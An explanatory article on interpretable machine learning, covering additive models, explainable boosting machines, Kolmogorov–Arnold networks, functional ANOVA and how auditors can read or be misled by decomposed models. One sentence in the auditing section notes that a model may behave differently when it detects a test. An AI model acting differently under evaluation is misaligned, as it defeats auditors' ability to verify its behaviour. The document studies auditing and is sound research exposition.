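# Whether structured function decompositions make learned models interpretable and auditable

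## What it means to decompose, inspect and audit a learned model

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer has fitted to examples and that turns inputs into outputs. A bank may use one to turn an applicant's income and debts into a credit score, and a hospital may use one to turn test results into a risk of death. The rule can contain a handful of numbers or hundreds of billions, and someone who reads the numbers in a large model learns almost nothing about how it will treat a given case. One response is to write the rule as a combination of small pieces, each simple enough to draw as a curve. People who do this usually hope to understand the model and to make it possible for an outsider to check it, but a method can achieve one without the other.

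### Functions, inputs and interactions

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard picture. Some unknown process connects cases to outcomes. A learning algorithm takes recorded cases with their outcomes and returns a function f that approximates the process. This learned function is the input-to-output rule that the trained model computes. In tabular data, each row is a case and each column is an input feature, or input. If the cases are lung patients, the inputs might be lung capacity in litres and the carbon monoxide level in exhaled breath. An audit examines f, which only approximates the process, so a perfectly faithful account of f may describe a rule that is wrong about the world.

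A one-variable function takes one number and returns one number, so a single graph shows all of it. A function of ten inputs has no such picture. Hence the appeal of the additive model, which gives each of the d inputs a curve of its own and adds up the results:

f(x1, …, xd) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fd(xd)

The model usually includes a constant as well. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, say these models are readable because one can plot each curve, or shape function, separately. Moving x1 from 3 to 4 changes the score by f1(4) − f1(3), whatever the other inputs are.

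That independence also limits what the form can represent. For example, two drugs may be harmless alone but dangerous together. If each input is 1 when the patient takes that drug and 0 when they don't, the risk is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 in every other case. For any sum of separate effects, f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) is 0, because every term cancels. For the drug risk it is 1, so no choice of curves can reproduce it. An effect that no sum of separate effects can reproduce is called an interaction. Additive models can include some interactions by adding functions of two inputs, which a reader can still inspect as heat maps.

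The other family of decompositions puts the sum inside a further function:

f(x1, …, xd) = g(h1(x1) + … + hd(xd))

The outer curve g lets inputs interact without any function of two variables. For example, positive numbers can be multiplied by adding their logarithms and applying the exponential to the sum. The drawback is that the effect of x1 then depends on the sum of the other terms. One such term cannot express every function, but by the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem of the 1950s, a sum of finitely many can express any continuous function on a bounded domain. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a trainable network on this idea, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), and allowed more layers than the theorem uses. Their example of a function that suits the extra depth is exp(sin(x1² + x2²) + sin(x3² + x4²)), which three layers of smooth curves reproduce.

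### Neural networks

The standard neural network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each of its units multiplies the inputs by learned weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve σ. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. With one hidden layer the whole network is

f(x) = W2 σ(W1x + b1) + b2

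where W1 and W2 are tables of weights and b1 and b2 are constants. A paper on insurance-linked bonds, *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026), puts this formula beside that of a KAN. Training an MLP adjusts the weights and leaves the shape of σ as it was. Training a KAN adjusts a separate curve on every connection, and the nodes only add.

KANs and MLPs differ less than they seem to, because each hidden unit of an MLP already has the nested form, with straight lines as the inner functions and σ as the outer one. Many networks that nobody can read are therefore also built from one-variable functions and addition, so any advantage a KAN has in readability must come from having few curves, or curves with recognisable shapes.

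Large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position. Attention layers carry information between positions. Feed-forward layers, which are MLPs, then transform each position separately. They hold about two-thirds of the model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Every layer adds its output to the vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, writes the stream after any number of layers as the initial vector plus everything the attention and feed-forward layers have added, leaving aside normalisation steps.

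This sum resembles an additive model, but it is additive in the layers' contributions rather than in the inputs. Each layer computes its contribution from the stream as earlier layers left it, so a late term can depend on every token that attention has brought in, with interactions of any order. No one can draw such a term as a curve.

### Two meanings of "superposition"

In mathematics, a superposition is a function made by substituting functions into one another. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) uses the word in this sense, and *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem is often called Kolmogorov's superposition theorem. Kolmogorov superposition means writing a function as nested sums of one-variable functions.

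Researchers who study the insides of networks use "feature" to mean a property that the network represents internally, such as a text being in French, rather than a column in a table. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the name "superposition" to a network representing more features than it has dimensions. When they trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions, it kept only the two most important if the features were often active together. When each feature was rarely active, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

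In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an even smaller example. Two independent features are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a single number stores the first minus the second. A positive number means that the first feature is present, and a negative number means that the second is. The method fails only when both are present, because the difference is then zero, just as it is when both are absent. This happens with probability p², or 1 in 10,000 if p is 1 in 100. One number can therefore store two rare features with few errors, but anyone who examines that number alone will find that it responds to two unrelated things. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis about why single units in large language models respond to mixtures of features.

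Kolmogorov superposition and feature superposition have no theory in common, despite the shared word. For that reason, Shi and colleagues left the Kolmogorov theorem and KANs out of their survey, along with quantum superposition. Kolmogorov superposition is a form in which someone may choose to write a function, while feature superposition makes an existing network harder to read. The KAN form does not rule out feature superposition among a KAN's hidden nodes.

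### The case for readable models, and a warning

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that there is little reason to accept an unreadable model when a readable one is as accurate. It opposes the common practice of training an opaque model and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. Its main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score of reoffending risk then widely used in US courts, which draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, three if-then rules were about as accurate. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. Otherwise they predict no arrest. Short rules also reduce the risk of clerical error because they need fewer entries. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than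 half of 130-item questionnaires will contain a mistake.

Rudin objects that an after-the-fact explanation that agrees with the model nine times in ten is wrong the tenth time, and the user does not know when. Rudin's deeper objection is that even an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs may reach them from different inputs. For example, age and criminal history correlate with race in the recidivism data, so a simple model could predict COMPAS scores fairly well from race even if COMPAS did not use race. Rudin holds that the news organisation ProPublica was therefore wrong to infer that COMPAS depended on race from a linear model fitted to its scores.

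Rudin's claim that readable models can be as accurate as black boxes is strongest for structured data with meaningful columns. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest whose organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations, an additive model performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Rudin's general argument is more speculative: when many different models fit the data about equally well (a "Rashomon set"), at least one of them is probably simple. Mumuni and Mumuni still present a trade-off between accuracy and readability as the general trend, though they grant that simple models compete well on simpler problems. Rudin concedes that readable models require expert knowledge to design and can be computationally hard to fit. Little of this evidence covers language, where a word's position in a prompt does not have a fixed meaning the way a table column does.

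*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) observed that researchers were claiming interpretability for their models while meaning different things by it, and separated three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third kind requires that the training procedure be well understood, for instance because it provably arrives at a single solution. Linear models have this third kind but can lack the other two. A linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and its weights have no plain meaning if engineers have combined the raw data into obscure inputs.

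Even a weight with a plain meaning can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether it also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. In both cases the weight describes the model accurately, but a doctor can't learn from it how vaccination affects flu risk.

### Four tests

Lipton recommended that anyone who claims interpretability say which kind they mean. Four properties of decompositions are worth distinguishing. Exactness is how closely the parts, when recombined, reproduce what the model computes. Uniqueness, or identifiability, means that only one set of parts of the chosen form yields the same function. Readability is whether a person can understand the parts and how they combine. Usefulness in an audit is whether someone other than the model's builder can use the parts to confirm a stated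 property or find a hidden fault.

A small invented case shows how they come apart. A lender scores applicants on two inputs, years in work and age, and the law forbids it to use age. Everyone in its records started work at 18, so in the records years in work always equals age minus 18. Three formulas then fit the past scores equally well:

| Formula for the score | Aged 28, ten years in work | Aged 40, ten years in work |
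|---|---|---|
| 2 × years in work | 20 | 20 |
| 2 × (age − 18) | 20 | 44 |
| years in work + (age − 18) | 20 | 32 |

Suppose the lender's model is the formula in the top row. An auditor who has only the past scores might fit the middle one, match every score, and report that the lender relies entirely on age. That formula is easy to read and exact on the records, but the finding is false because the records don't determine a unique formula. An auditor who can query the model can tell the three formulas apart by scoring one invented applicant, aged 40 with ten years in work. The lender's records also fit all three formulas equally well, so another training run might produce one of the others instead of the lawful one.

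The example also shows that exactness means little without a stated range of inputs. The three formulas agree on the records but differ for some other possible applicants. In the nested form, the parts can vary even when the function is the same everywhere. Some ambiguities are harmful, but this one can be harmless. For example, no output changes if every inner function is doubled and the outer function halves their total before doing anything else.

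A description of a model can also be exact or readable without being both. For example, a complete list of a network's weights, with instructions for combining them, is exact but unreadable, while the statement "older applicants score higher" is readable but leaves out nearly everything about the model.

Researchers who decompose networks after training draw similar distinctions. Barez and colleagues propose judging decompositions on five dimensions, including completeness, stability when the analysis is repeated from another random start, and human interpretability. They measure practical value directly, as the probability that a person fixes an error with the explanation minus the probability without it. They also require evidence that a part causes the behaviour it is meant to explain. Researchers have to establish this by experiment in a network, whereas it is automatic in an additive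 model, where deleting a curve changes the score by exactly the curve's height. Shi and colleagues grade claims about internal features on six levels. They warn that a substitute can preserve a network's behaviour without reproducing its original computation, which extends Rudin's point about COMPAS to the inside of a model.

### What an auditor wants to establish

An auditor usually starts by asking which inputs matter. Attribution methods address this for almost any model by dividing the credit for a prediction among the inputs, but as Barez and colleagues point out, they do not show what the model does with those inputs. In an additive model, the auditor can see directly that an input has no effect if its curve is flat and it appears in no pair function.

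The auditor next examines how the output changes with an input, either across the whole population or for one person who has been refused a loan. In a purely additive model, the same curve shows both. With a nested form, the auditor must also know the other inputs, because they determine which part of the outer curve applies. The person refused also has an interest in contesting the decision. Lipton argued that for decisions to be contestable, explanations must make claims that could turn out false, and there must be a way to change the decision when they do. "Your debt ratio lowered your score by 14 points" is an example of such a claim.

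An auditor will find it harder to determine whether a forbidden influence is present. Anyone can see whether race is an input column, but prior arrests may carry information about race. Even an exact curve for prior arrests does not show how much, so the auditor needs data on race from outside the model. Proving absence is harder still. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one, and that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A complete decomposition would let an auditor go through every part of the model, but an incomplete one leaves a remainder that may contain the fault.

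Finally, the auditor wants to know whether the builder can fix a fault. In an additive model, the builder can change one curve and work out beforehand how every score will change. In a large network, according to Barez and colleagues, finding the mechanism behind a behaviour does not guarantee control over that behaviour, because other components may compensate. Even in a simple model, if the lender deletes age and retrains, the training algorithm can move the same influence onto any remaining input correlated with age.

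## How additive models are fitted and read

The curves of an additive model show an auditor how the model uses each input, provided the auditor knows the scale of the heights and what a height of zero means. The fitting procedure also affects the curves, because it influences how the model divides an effect among inputs that carry similar information.

### From curves to a probability

A sum of curves can take any value. That suits a house price but not a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. The generalized additive model, or GAM, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1986, therefore adds its curves on a converted scale:

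g(E[y | x]) = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fd(xd)

Here E[y | x] is the average outcome y for cases with inputs x, β0 is a constant called the intercept, and g is the link function, which converts the average outcome to the scale on which the model adds its terms. When the outcome is an ordinary number, g usually leaves the average unchanged. When the outcome is yes or no, the average is the probability p of a yes, and g usually converts it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The model converts a total s back to a probability by computing 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

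Suppose a hospital's model predicts whether a patient will die, using age, blood pressure and heart rate. For one patient it adds up these numbers:

| Part of the model | Contribution | Running total | Probability at that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Age | +0.8 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| Blood pressure | +0.5 | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| Heart rate | −0.3 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

A feature's contribution in log-odds is the same whatever order the contributions are added in, but the change it makes to the probability depends on the order. Age raises the probability by 11 percentage points if it is added first and by 13 if it is added last. An auditor should therefore compare contributions in log-odds and convert only the total to a probability.

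Suppose the doctors decide that the blood pressure curve is too high in this patient's range and lower it there by 0.4. The patient's total falls to −1.4 and the probability to 0.20. For another patient in the same range, the total falls from 2.0 to 1.6 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.83. Both patients' odds shrink by a third, and predictions for patients outside the range don't change.

On the probability scale, this is the nested form with an outer curve the modeller chose in advance. If the outer curve is also fitted to the data, the result is one Kolmogorov–Arnold unit, as Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026) point out in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*.

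The zero point of each curve is a convention. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, note that adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another changes no predictions. Fitting software usually centers each curve by shifting it until its average over the training data is zero and moving the difference into the intercept. The +0.8 for age therefore means that this patient's age contributes 0.8 more than the average contribution of age in the training data. If the hospital centered the same model on a younger group of patients, the +0.8 would become larger and the intercept smaller, but every prediction would stay the same. Centering does not remove concurvity, a deeper ambiguity that arises when inputs are related to one another.

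### Backfitting

To fit a curve, a computer must describe it with a few numbers. Statisticians usually use a spline, a smooth curve built as a weighted sum of fixed, simple bumps. The computer learns the weights from the data, and a penalty on roughness keeps the curve from fitting noise.

The right curve for age depends on how much of the outcome blood pressure already explains, and vice versa. Hastie and Tibshirani addressed this difficulty with backfitting. For each input in turn, the algorithm subtracts all the other inputs' curves from the outcomes and fits that input's curve to what remains (the residuals). It repeats this cycle until the curves stop changing.

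A small invented case shows what happens along the way. Recovery from an operation takes 5 days, plus 10 if the patient is old and 10 if blood pressure is high. Of eight patients, three are old with high blood pressure, three are young with normal blood pressure, and there is one of each mixed kind. The average stay is 15 days, and the correct centered contributions are +5 for being old and +5 for high blood pressure, with −5 for their opposites. Backfitting that starts with age gives:

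| Cycle | Contribution of being old | Contribution of high blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.50 | +3.75 |
| 2 | +5.63 | +4.69 |
| 3 | +5.16 | +4.92 |
| Limit | +5 | +5 |

At first, the model attributes some of the effect of blood pressure to age, because old patients tend to have high blood pressure. The later cycles correct this, but only because the data include the two mixed patients. Without them, the first cycle would attribute the entire effect to age, and the later cycles would leave it there.

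For yes-or-no outcomes, the algorithm first computes each case's current total in log-odds, s, and the matching probability, p. It then runs backfitting on an adjusted outcome, s + (y − p) / (p(1 − p)), weighting each case by p(1 − p). It repeats both steps with the new curves until they converge. Statistical software has largely stopped using backfitting. According to *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), software can now estimate all the curves by maximising a single criterion that includes the roughness penalty.

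### Boosted trees and pairs of inputs

Smooth splines tend to miss sudden jumps, such as a change in treatment at a fixed age. In 2012 Yin Lou and colleagues proposed building the curves from shallow decision trees instead. A tree that uses only one input splits that input's range into a few intervals and assigns a number to each. The algorithm starts with every curve at zero. In each round, it fits a small tree to the current residuals for each input in turn, using that input alone, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the input's curve. Zhang and colleagues explain that this boosting procedure extends the existing curves a little at a time, whereas backfitting replaces an input's curve with a new one each time it returns to that input.

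The small steps change how credit is divided among related inputs early on. With the eight patients above and a step size of 0.1, the first round gives +0.75 to being old and +0.71 to high blood pressure, whereas backfitting gave +7.50 and +3.75. After thousands of rounds, each input has thousands of trees. Each tree is a step function of its input, and so is their sum, so the reader can look at one graph per input, which replaces the trees exactly.

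Each interaction between two inputs needs its own term. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, and a model with 190 heat maps would be hard to read. In 2013 Lou and colleagues introduced FAST, a selection method that fits the single-input curves first and then repeatedly adds the pair that most reduces the remaining error.

Residuals from an additive fit can reveal an interaction, as in the example of two drugs that are dangerous only together. The true risk is 1 for patients who take both drugs and 0 for everyone else. If equal numbers of patients take neither drug, only the first, only the second, or both, the best additive fit predicts a risk of −0.25 for neither, 0.25 for either one alone and 0.75 for both. The residuals are therefore +0.25, −0.25 and +0.25. For each drug, they average to zero among patients who take it and among those who don't, so adjusting either drug's curve cannot improve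 the fit. Adding a function of both drugs together removes the residuals completely.

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Harsha Nori and colleagues released in 2019, combines round-robin boosting with a selection of input pairs. Greenwell describes its explanations as exact in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, and they are exact in the sense that the graphs add up to the model's score. Pairs make the model harder to read because the effect of one input is spread over its own curve and every heat map it appears in, and how to divide a heat map between its two inputs is partly a matter of convention.

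### Neural additive models

Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues (2021) replaced the trees with neural networks. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each input and adds their outputs. Ordinary network training adjusts all the networks at once instead of cycling through the inputs. Nobody can read the networks' weights, but each network has one input and one output, so one can plot it as a curve and read that instead.

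The original design included special units for fitting sharp jumps, but Zhang and colleagues report that later work found ordinary ReLU units performed better in practice. Other variants save computation. The neural basis model, for instance, builds every input's curve from one shared set of learned basic curves. Modeling interactions takes a lot of computation because each term needs its own network, and twenty inputs form 1,140 triples. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* that neural versions therefore usually stop at single inputs and pairs.

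### What the additive form costs in accuracy

How much accuracy one loses depends on whether the model includes pairs and on what it has to predict. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares several models on 24 public datasets. One is XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees that can combine any number of inputs. For six of the datasets the results were:

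| Prediction task | EBM, curves only | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike rentals (error) | 100.2 | 54.8 | 39.4 |
| Noise of an aircraft wing section (error, decibels) | 4.54 | 2.05 | 1.54 |
| California house prices (error, $100,000) | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Customers leaving a company (accuracy) | 88.7% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Income above a threshold (accuracy) | 87.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
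| Reoffending, COMPAS data (accuracy) | 68.3% | 68.4% | 66.4% |

The errors are root-mean-square errors, which weigh large misses heavily. XGBoost clearly outperformed the curves-only model on 12 of the 14 numerical tasks but only 5 of the 10 yes-or-no tasks. XGBoost ran with fixed settings, and tuning would probably remove its deficit on the COMPAS data. Neural additive models did worse than curves-only EBMs on nearly all the numerical tasks, though they were also untuned and trained for only ten passes through the data.

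Cheon and colleagues found the same split between numerical and yes-or-no outcomes in a larger test, which compared EBMs with pairs to LightGBM, another program for boosted trees. Their results for 35 numerical tasks imply that the EBM's error was on average about 22% higher than LightGBM's. On 32 yes-or-no tasks the two were level, with an average AUC of 0.895 for the EBM and 0.894 for LightGBM. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The 22% may overstate how much accuracy the additive form loses, because they tuned LightGBM for each task and left the EBM at its default settings.

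They also measured the effect of interactions among three or more inputs. Their own model, which adds up many nested units, can express interactions of any order, and they split each fitted model into single-input effects, pair effects and higher-order interactions. The first two typically accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the model's predictions. Removing the higher-order interactions raised the error by a median of 4.1%, but on four tasks the error more than tripled. This can happen when the model is very accurate, because even a small discarded part may be larger than the original error. In a more typical task, predicting house sale prices around Seattle, the full model's error was about $100,000, compared with $104,000 using single-input and pair effects and $125,000 using single-input effects alone.

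Broader surveys are more favourable to additive models. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data, though additive models can still be less accurate on particular tasks, such as the bike rentals.

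Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers that tested GAMs and neural networks on the same data, covering 430 datasets, and found no consistent winner. Networks tended to do better with more rows and more inputs, although their advantage narrowed over the years. The review provides little evidence about strong networks or large problems, because the median dataset had 1,400 rows and seven inputs, and 70% of the networks whose depth was reported had a single hidden layer.

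EBMs are a strong choice among interpretable models for predicting numerical outcomes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, and EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best on numerical tasks. On yes-or-no tasks, the ranking of methods was not stable, and dataset characteristics did not help predict which method would perform best.

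Boosted trees may also be too weak a baseline by now. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tabular tasks, recent neural networks and pretrained models matched or beat them. The loss relative to the best available model can therefore be larger than the comparisons with XGBoost and LightGBM show.

### Models that are additive only within regions

An interaction can also be shown as separate curves instead of a heat map. In the bike data, rentals on working days peak during the morning and evening commutes, while on days off they rise to one broad peak around midday. A single curve for the hour averages the two patterns and fits neither. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* proposes the conditionally additive local model (CALM), which uses one curve for working days and another for days off. In general, each input has one or more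 curves, and simple conditions on the other inputs determine which one applies. The prediction is still a sum with one term per input.

Training starts by fitting an XGBoost model, with all its interactions, to the data. The algorithm then examines how that model's predictions change with each input. In an additive model, changing the hour from 8 to 10 would have the same effect in every case, so variation in the effect is a sign of interaction. For the inputs with the most variation, the algorithm looks for conditions that divide the cases into more uniform groups. By default it allows two successive splits, so each input has at most four curves. It keeps a set of splits only if they bring the sum of curves noticeably closer to the XGBoost model, so an interaction that XGBoost missed cannot appear in the result. Finally, it discards the XGBoost model and fits the curves to the data by round-robin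 boosting, updating each curve only with the cases it applies to.

The curves for one input must now average to zero jointly, because centering each one separately would erase the difference in level between working days and days off.

An auditor can answer some questions directly from such a model. At 8 a.m., the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Moving from 8 to 10 a.m. lowers the prediction by 353 on every working day and raises it by 134 on every day off. In an EBM with pairwise terms, the same move on a working day usually lowers the prediction by 257 to 430, depending on the other inputs.

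Other changes cannot be calculated exactly from one curve. In the bike model, the temperature curve has one version for hours up to 6 in the morning and another from 7 onwards. Moving the hour past that point switches the temperature curve, so the prediction jumps by between 36 and 334 rentals, an amount that the curve for the hour does not show. The plots mark such points with a dotted line and an arrow for the direction of the jump.

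CALMs were more accurate than curves-only EBMs on 11 of the 24 datasets and about equally accurate on the other 13. Where XGBoost beat the curves-only model, CALMs typically closed about a third of the gap. On the bike data, the error fell from 100.2 to 62.4. EBMs with pairs were more accurate than CALMs on 11 datasets and less accurate on only one. A CALM can do better when three inputs interact through simple conditions, because no sum of pair functions can reproduce that kind of interaction. In a simulated example, the CALM explained 99% of the variation, against 71% for the EBM with pairs. But a CALM has to approximate a smooth interaction between two inputs with several separate curves, while a heat map captures it directly.

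In exchange, the reader has on average about eight more curves to read than in a plain GAM, whereas an EBM with pairs adds 14 or 15 heat maps. The number varies widely, and a model of household energy use needed almost 35 extra curves. Allowing a third split raises the share of the gap closed on numerical tasks from 37% to 49%, but it roughly doubles the number of interactions. The hour then has eight curves in the bike model, and all of its hidden jumps can go either way. Each combination of conditions also gives a different additive model, so a CALM with ten inputs and four curves each can contain over a million of them. An auditor who understands the one that applies to a given person has not thereby checked the others.

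The conditions are fairly stable. When the model was refitted on five overlapping portions of each dataset, 71% of the inputs received the same set of conditioning inputs every time. This figure includes inputs that never received any conditions, so it is weaker evidence about the stability of the interactions the model finds.

In a direct test of readability, 25 people, about half of whom rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, answered questions about the hour feature in the bike model. They got only 54% right with the simpler CALM plots and 34% with a curve and heat maps. The comparison rests on two questions. Everyone also saw the CALM plots first, after a warm-up with plots of the same kind, so practice may explain some of the difference.

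## When the parts of an additive model are unique

The graphs of an EBM add up exactly to its score, but so would many other sets of graphs. A modeller can move part of a heat map into the curves of its two inputs without changing any prediction. When two inputs carry similar information, the modeller can also shift part of the effect from one input's curve to the other's with almost no change in the predictions on the data. An auditor who reads that age adds 0.8 to a score therefore needs to know what rule fixed that number, and whether an equally accurate model would have given a different one.

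### Functional ANOVA

Any function of d inputs can take the form

f(x) = f0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj) + … + f1…d(x1, …, xd)

with a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair, and so on up to a term that contains every input. On its own this form settles nothing, because the last term could be the whole function and all the others zero. Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance), which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948, adds a condition. Every term except f0 must average to zero over each of its inputs while its other inputs stay fixed.

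If the inputs are independent, only one set of terms meets this condition. Averaging both sides over all the inputs removes every term but f0, so f0 must be the mean of f. Fixing x1 and averaging over the rest removes every term that contains another input and leaves f0 + f1(x1). Hence

f1(x1) = E[f | x1] − f0

f12(x1, x2) = E[f | x1, x2] − f1(x1) − f2(x2) − f0

and the larger terms follow in the same way. The terms are also uncorrelated with one another. Their variances therefore add up to the variance of f, as Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, explain, and an analyst can state what share of the variation each term accounts for.

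The two drugs that are dangerous only together make a convenient example. With 1 for a patient who takes a drug and 0 for one who doesn't, the risk is f = x1·x2. Suppose that doctors prescribe the drugs independently, and compare a population in which half the patients take each drug with one in which nine in ten do:

| Term | Half take each drug | Nine in ten take each drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 0.25 | 0.81 |
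| Taking drug 1 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Not taking drug 1 | −0.25 | −0.81 |
| Pair term, both drugs | +0.25 | +0.01 |
| Pair term, one drug only | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Pair term, neither drug | +0.25 | +0.81 |
| Interaction's share of the variance | 33% | 5% |

The function and every patient's risk are the same in both columns. The effects differ because functional ANOVA measures them from the population average, and where nearly everyone takes both drugs, the patients who depart from that average are those who skip one. In either column, adding the pair terms for "both" and "neither" and subtracting twice the pair term for "one drug only" gives 1. The interaction can therefore be detected in both populations, but its estimated importance depends on which population is used.

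This can mislead anyone who compares groups. If two hospitals use the same risk model and one prescribes far more of both drugs, the effect of drug 1 will look different in the two hospitals even though the model scores patients the same way in both. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns about this kind of error when analysts use decompositions to explain why outcomes differ between populations.

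Interactions also depend on the scale of the output. For positive inputs, x1·x2 contains an interaction, but its logarithm, log x1 + log x2, does not. Similarly, a hospital model with no pair terms in log-odds still has interactions in probability.

Two inputs of a smooth function interact on a given scale if the slope with respect to one changes with the other. Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) use this in *SAILS* to study non-additive models. They measure how a black-box model's output responds to small changes in one input, then fit an additive model to those responses to show the form of each pairwise interaction. The method can fail when inputs are strongly correlated.

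### Purifying the pair terms

Training algorithms do not usually impose the zero-mean condition on pair terms. A program might store the drug risk as a heat map with a 1 for patients who take both drugs, and a flat curve for each drug alone. It might instead store two curves that each add 1 for taking a drug, and a heat map that subtracts 1 for patients who take at least one. Both versions give a risk of 1 for taking both drugs and 0 otherwise, but someone who looked only at the curves in the second version would conclude that each drug is dangerous by itself. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses examples like this to argue that nobody should interpret a model with pair terms until it is in a standard form.

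The purification procedure works on any model whose terms are step functions, including EBMs and other tree-based models. It computes the weighted average of each row of a heat map, subtracts that average from the row and adds it to the curve of the input that defines the rows. It then does the same with the columns, and repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero. Finally, it centers the curves.

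In the first version of the drug model, with half the patients taking each drug, the row for patients who take drug 1 contains 0 and 1. Moving the row's average of 0.5 into the curve for drug 1 leaves −0.5 and +0.5 in the row. The columns then average −0.25 and +0.25, and subtracting these leaves a heat map of +0.25 and −0.25, as in the table above. No prediction changes at any stage. One pass is enough here because every cell has the same weight. Lengerich and colleagues proved that, with unequal weights, the number of passes grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

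Purification can change a model's effects substantially. In a model of California house prices, the original heat map for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This oddity came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco, and purification removed it. In models trained to imitate COMPAS scores, many of XGBoost's single-input effects had the opposite sign to those in other additive models before purification, but the effects agreed much better afterwards. EBMs need less correction because they fit the single-input curves before the pairs. In an EBM of deaths in intensive care, purification left the age curve almost unchanged but clearly altered the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many pairs.

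Purification can also change how an experiment's results are interpreted. In 2016 Wright, Ziegler and König tested whether random forests, which average many decision trees, can detect interactions between genes. Four of their five simulated genetic models contained an interaction, with very different formulas. Lengerich and colleagues found that all four had pure interactions of the same size, while the single-gene effects varied threefold. The forests had been better at finding interactions between genes with strong effects of their own, a more favourable result than the original study reported.

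### When inputs depend on each other

The formulas for f1 and f12 count some effects twice if the inputs are related. Suppose that three of eight patients take both drugs, three take neither, one takes only drug 1, and one takes only drug 2. The mean risk is 3/8, or 0.375. Of the four patients on drug 1, three also take drug 2, so their average risk is 0.75 and the formula gives drug 1 an effect of +0.375, the same as it gives drug 2. Part of each effect comes from the other drug, which these patients usually take as well.

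Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007 replaced the original condition with one that suits dependent inputs. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its inputs. For example, the pair term f12 must be uncorrelated with any function of x1 or x2 alone, but f1 and f2 may correlate with each other. For the eight patients, this condition gives each drug an effect of +0.25 or −0.25. The pair term is +0.125 for patients who take both drugs or neither, and −0.375 for those who take only one.

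The terms are unique if the data cover the possible combinations of inputs well enough. One simple sufficient condition, stated by Bénard (2025) in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, is that the inputs fill a box and their probability density stays between two positive bounds everywhere in it. Chastaing and colleagues proved uniqueness under a weaker condition. For every way of dividing the inputs into two groups, each combination of values must be at least some fixed fraction as likely as it would be if the groups were independent. When the inputs are dependent, the variances of the terms no longer add up to the variance of f, so calculating each term's share also requires dividing up the covariances.

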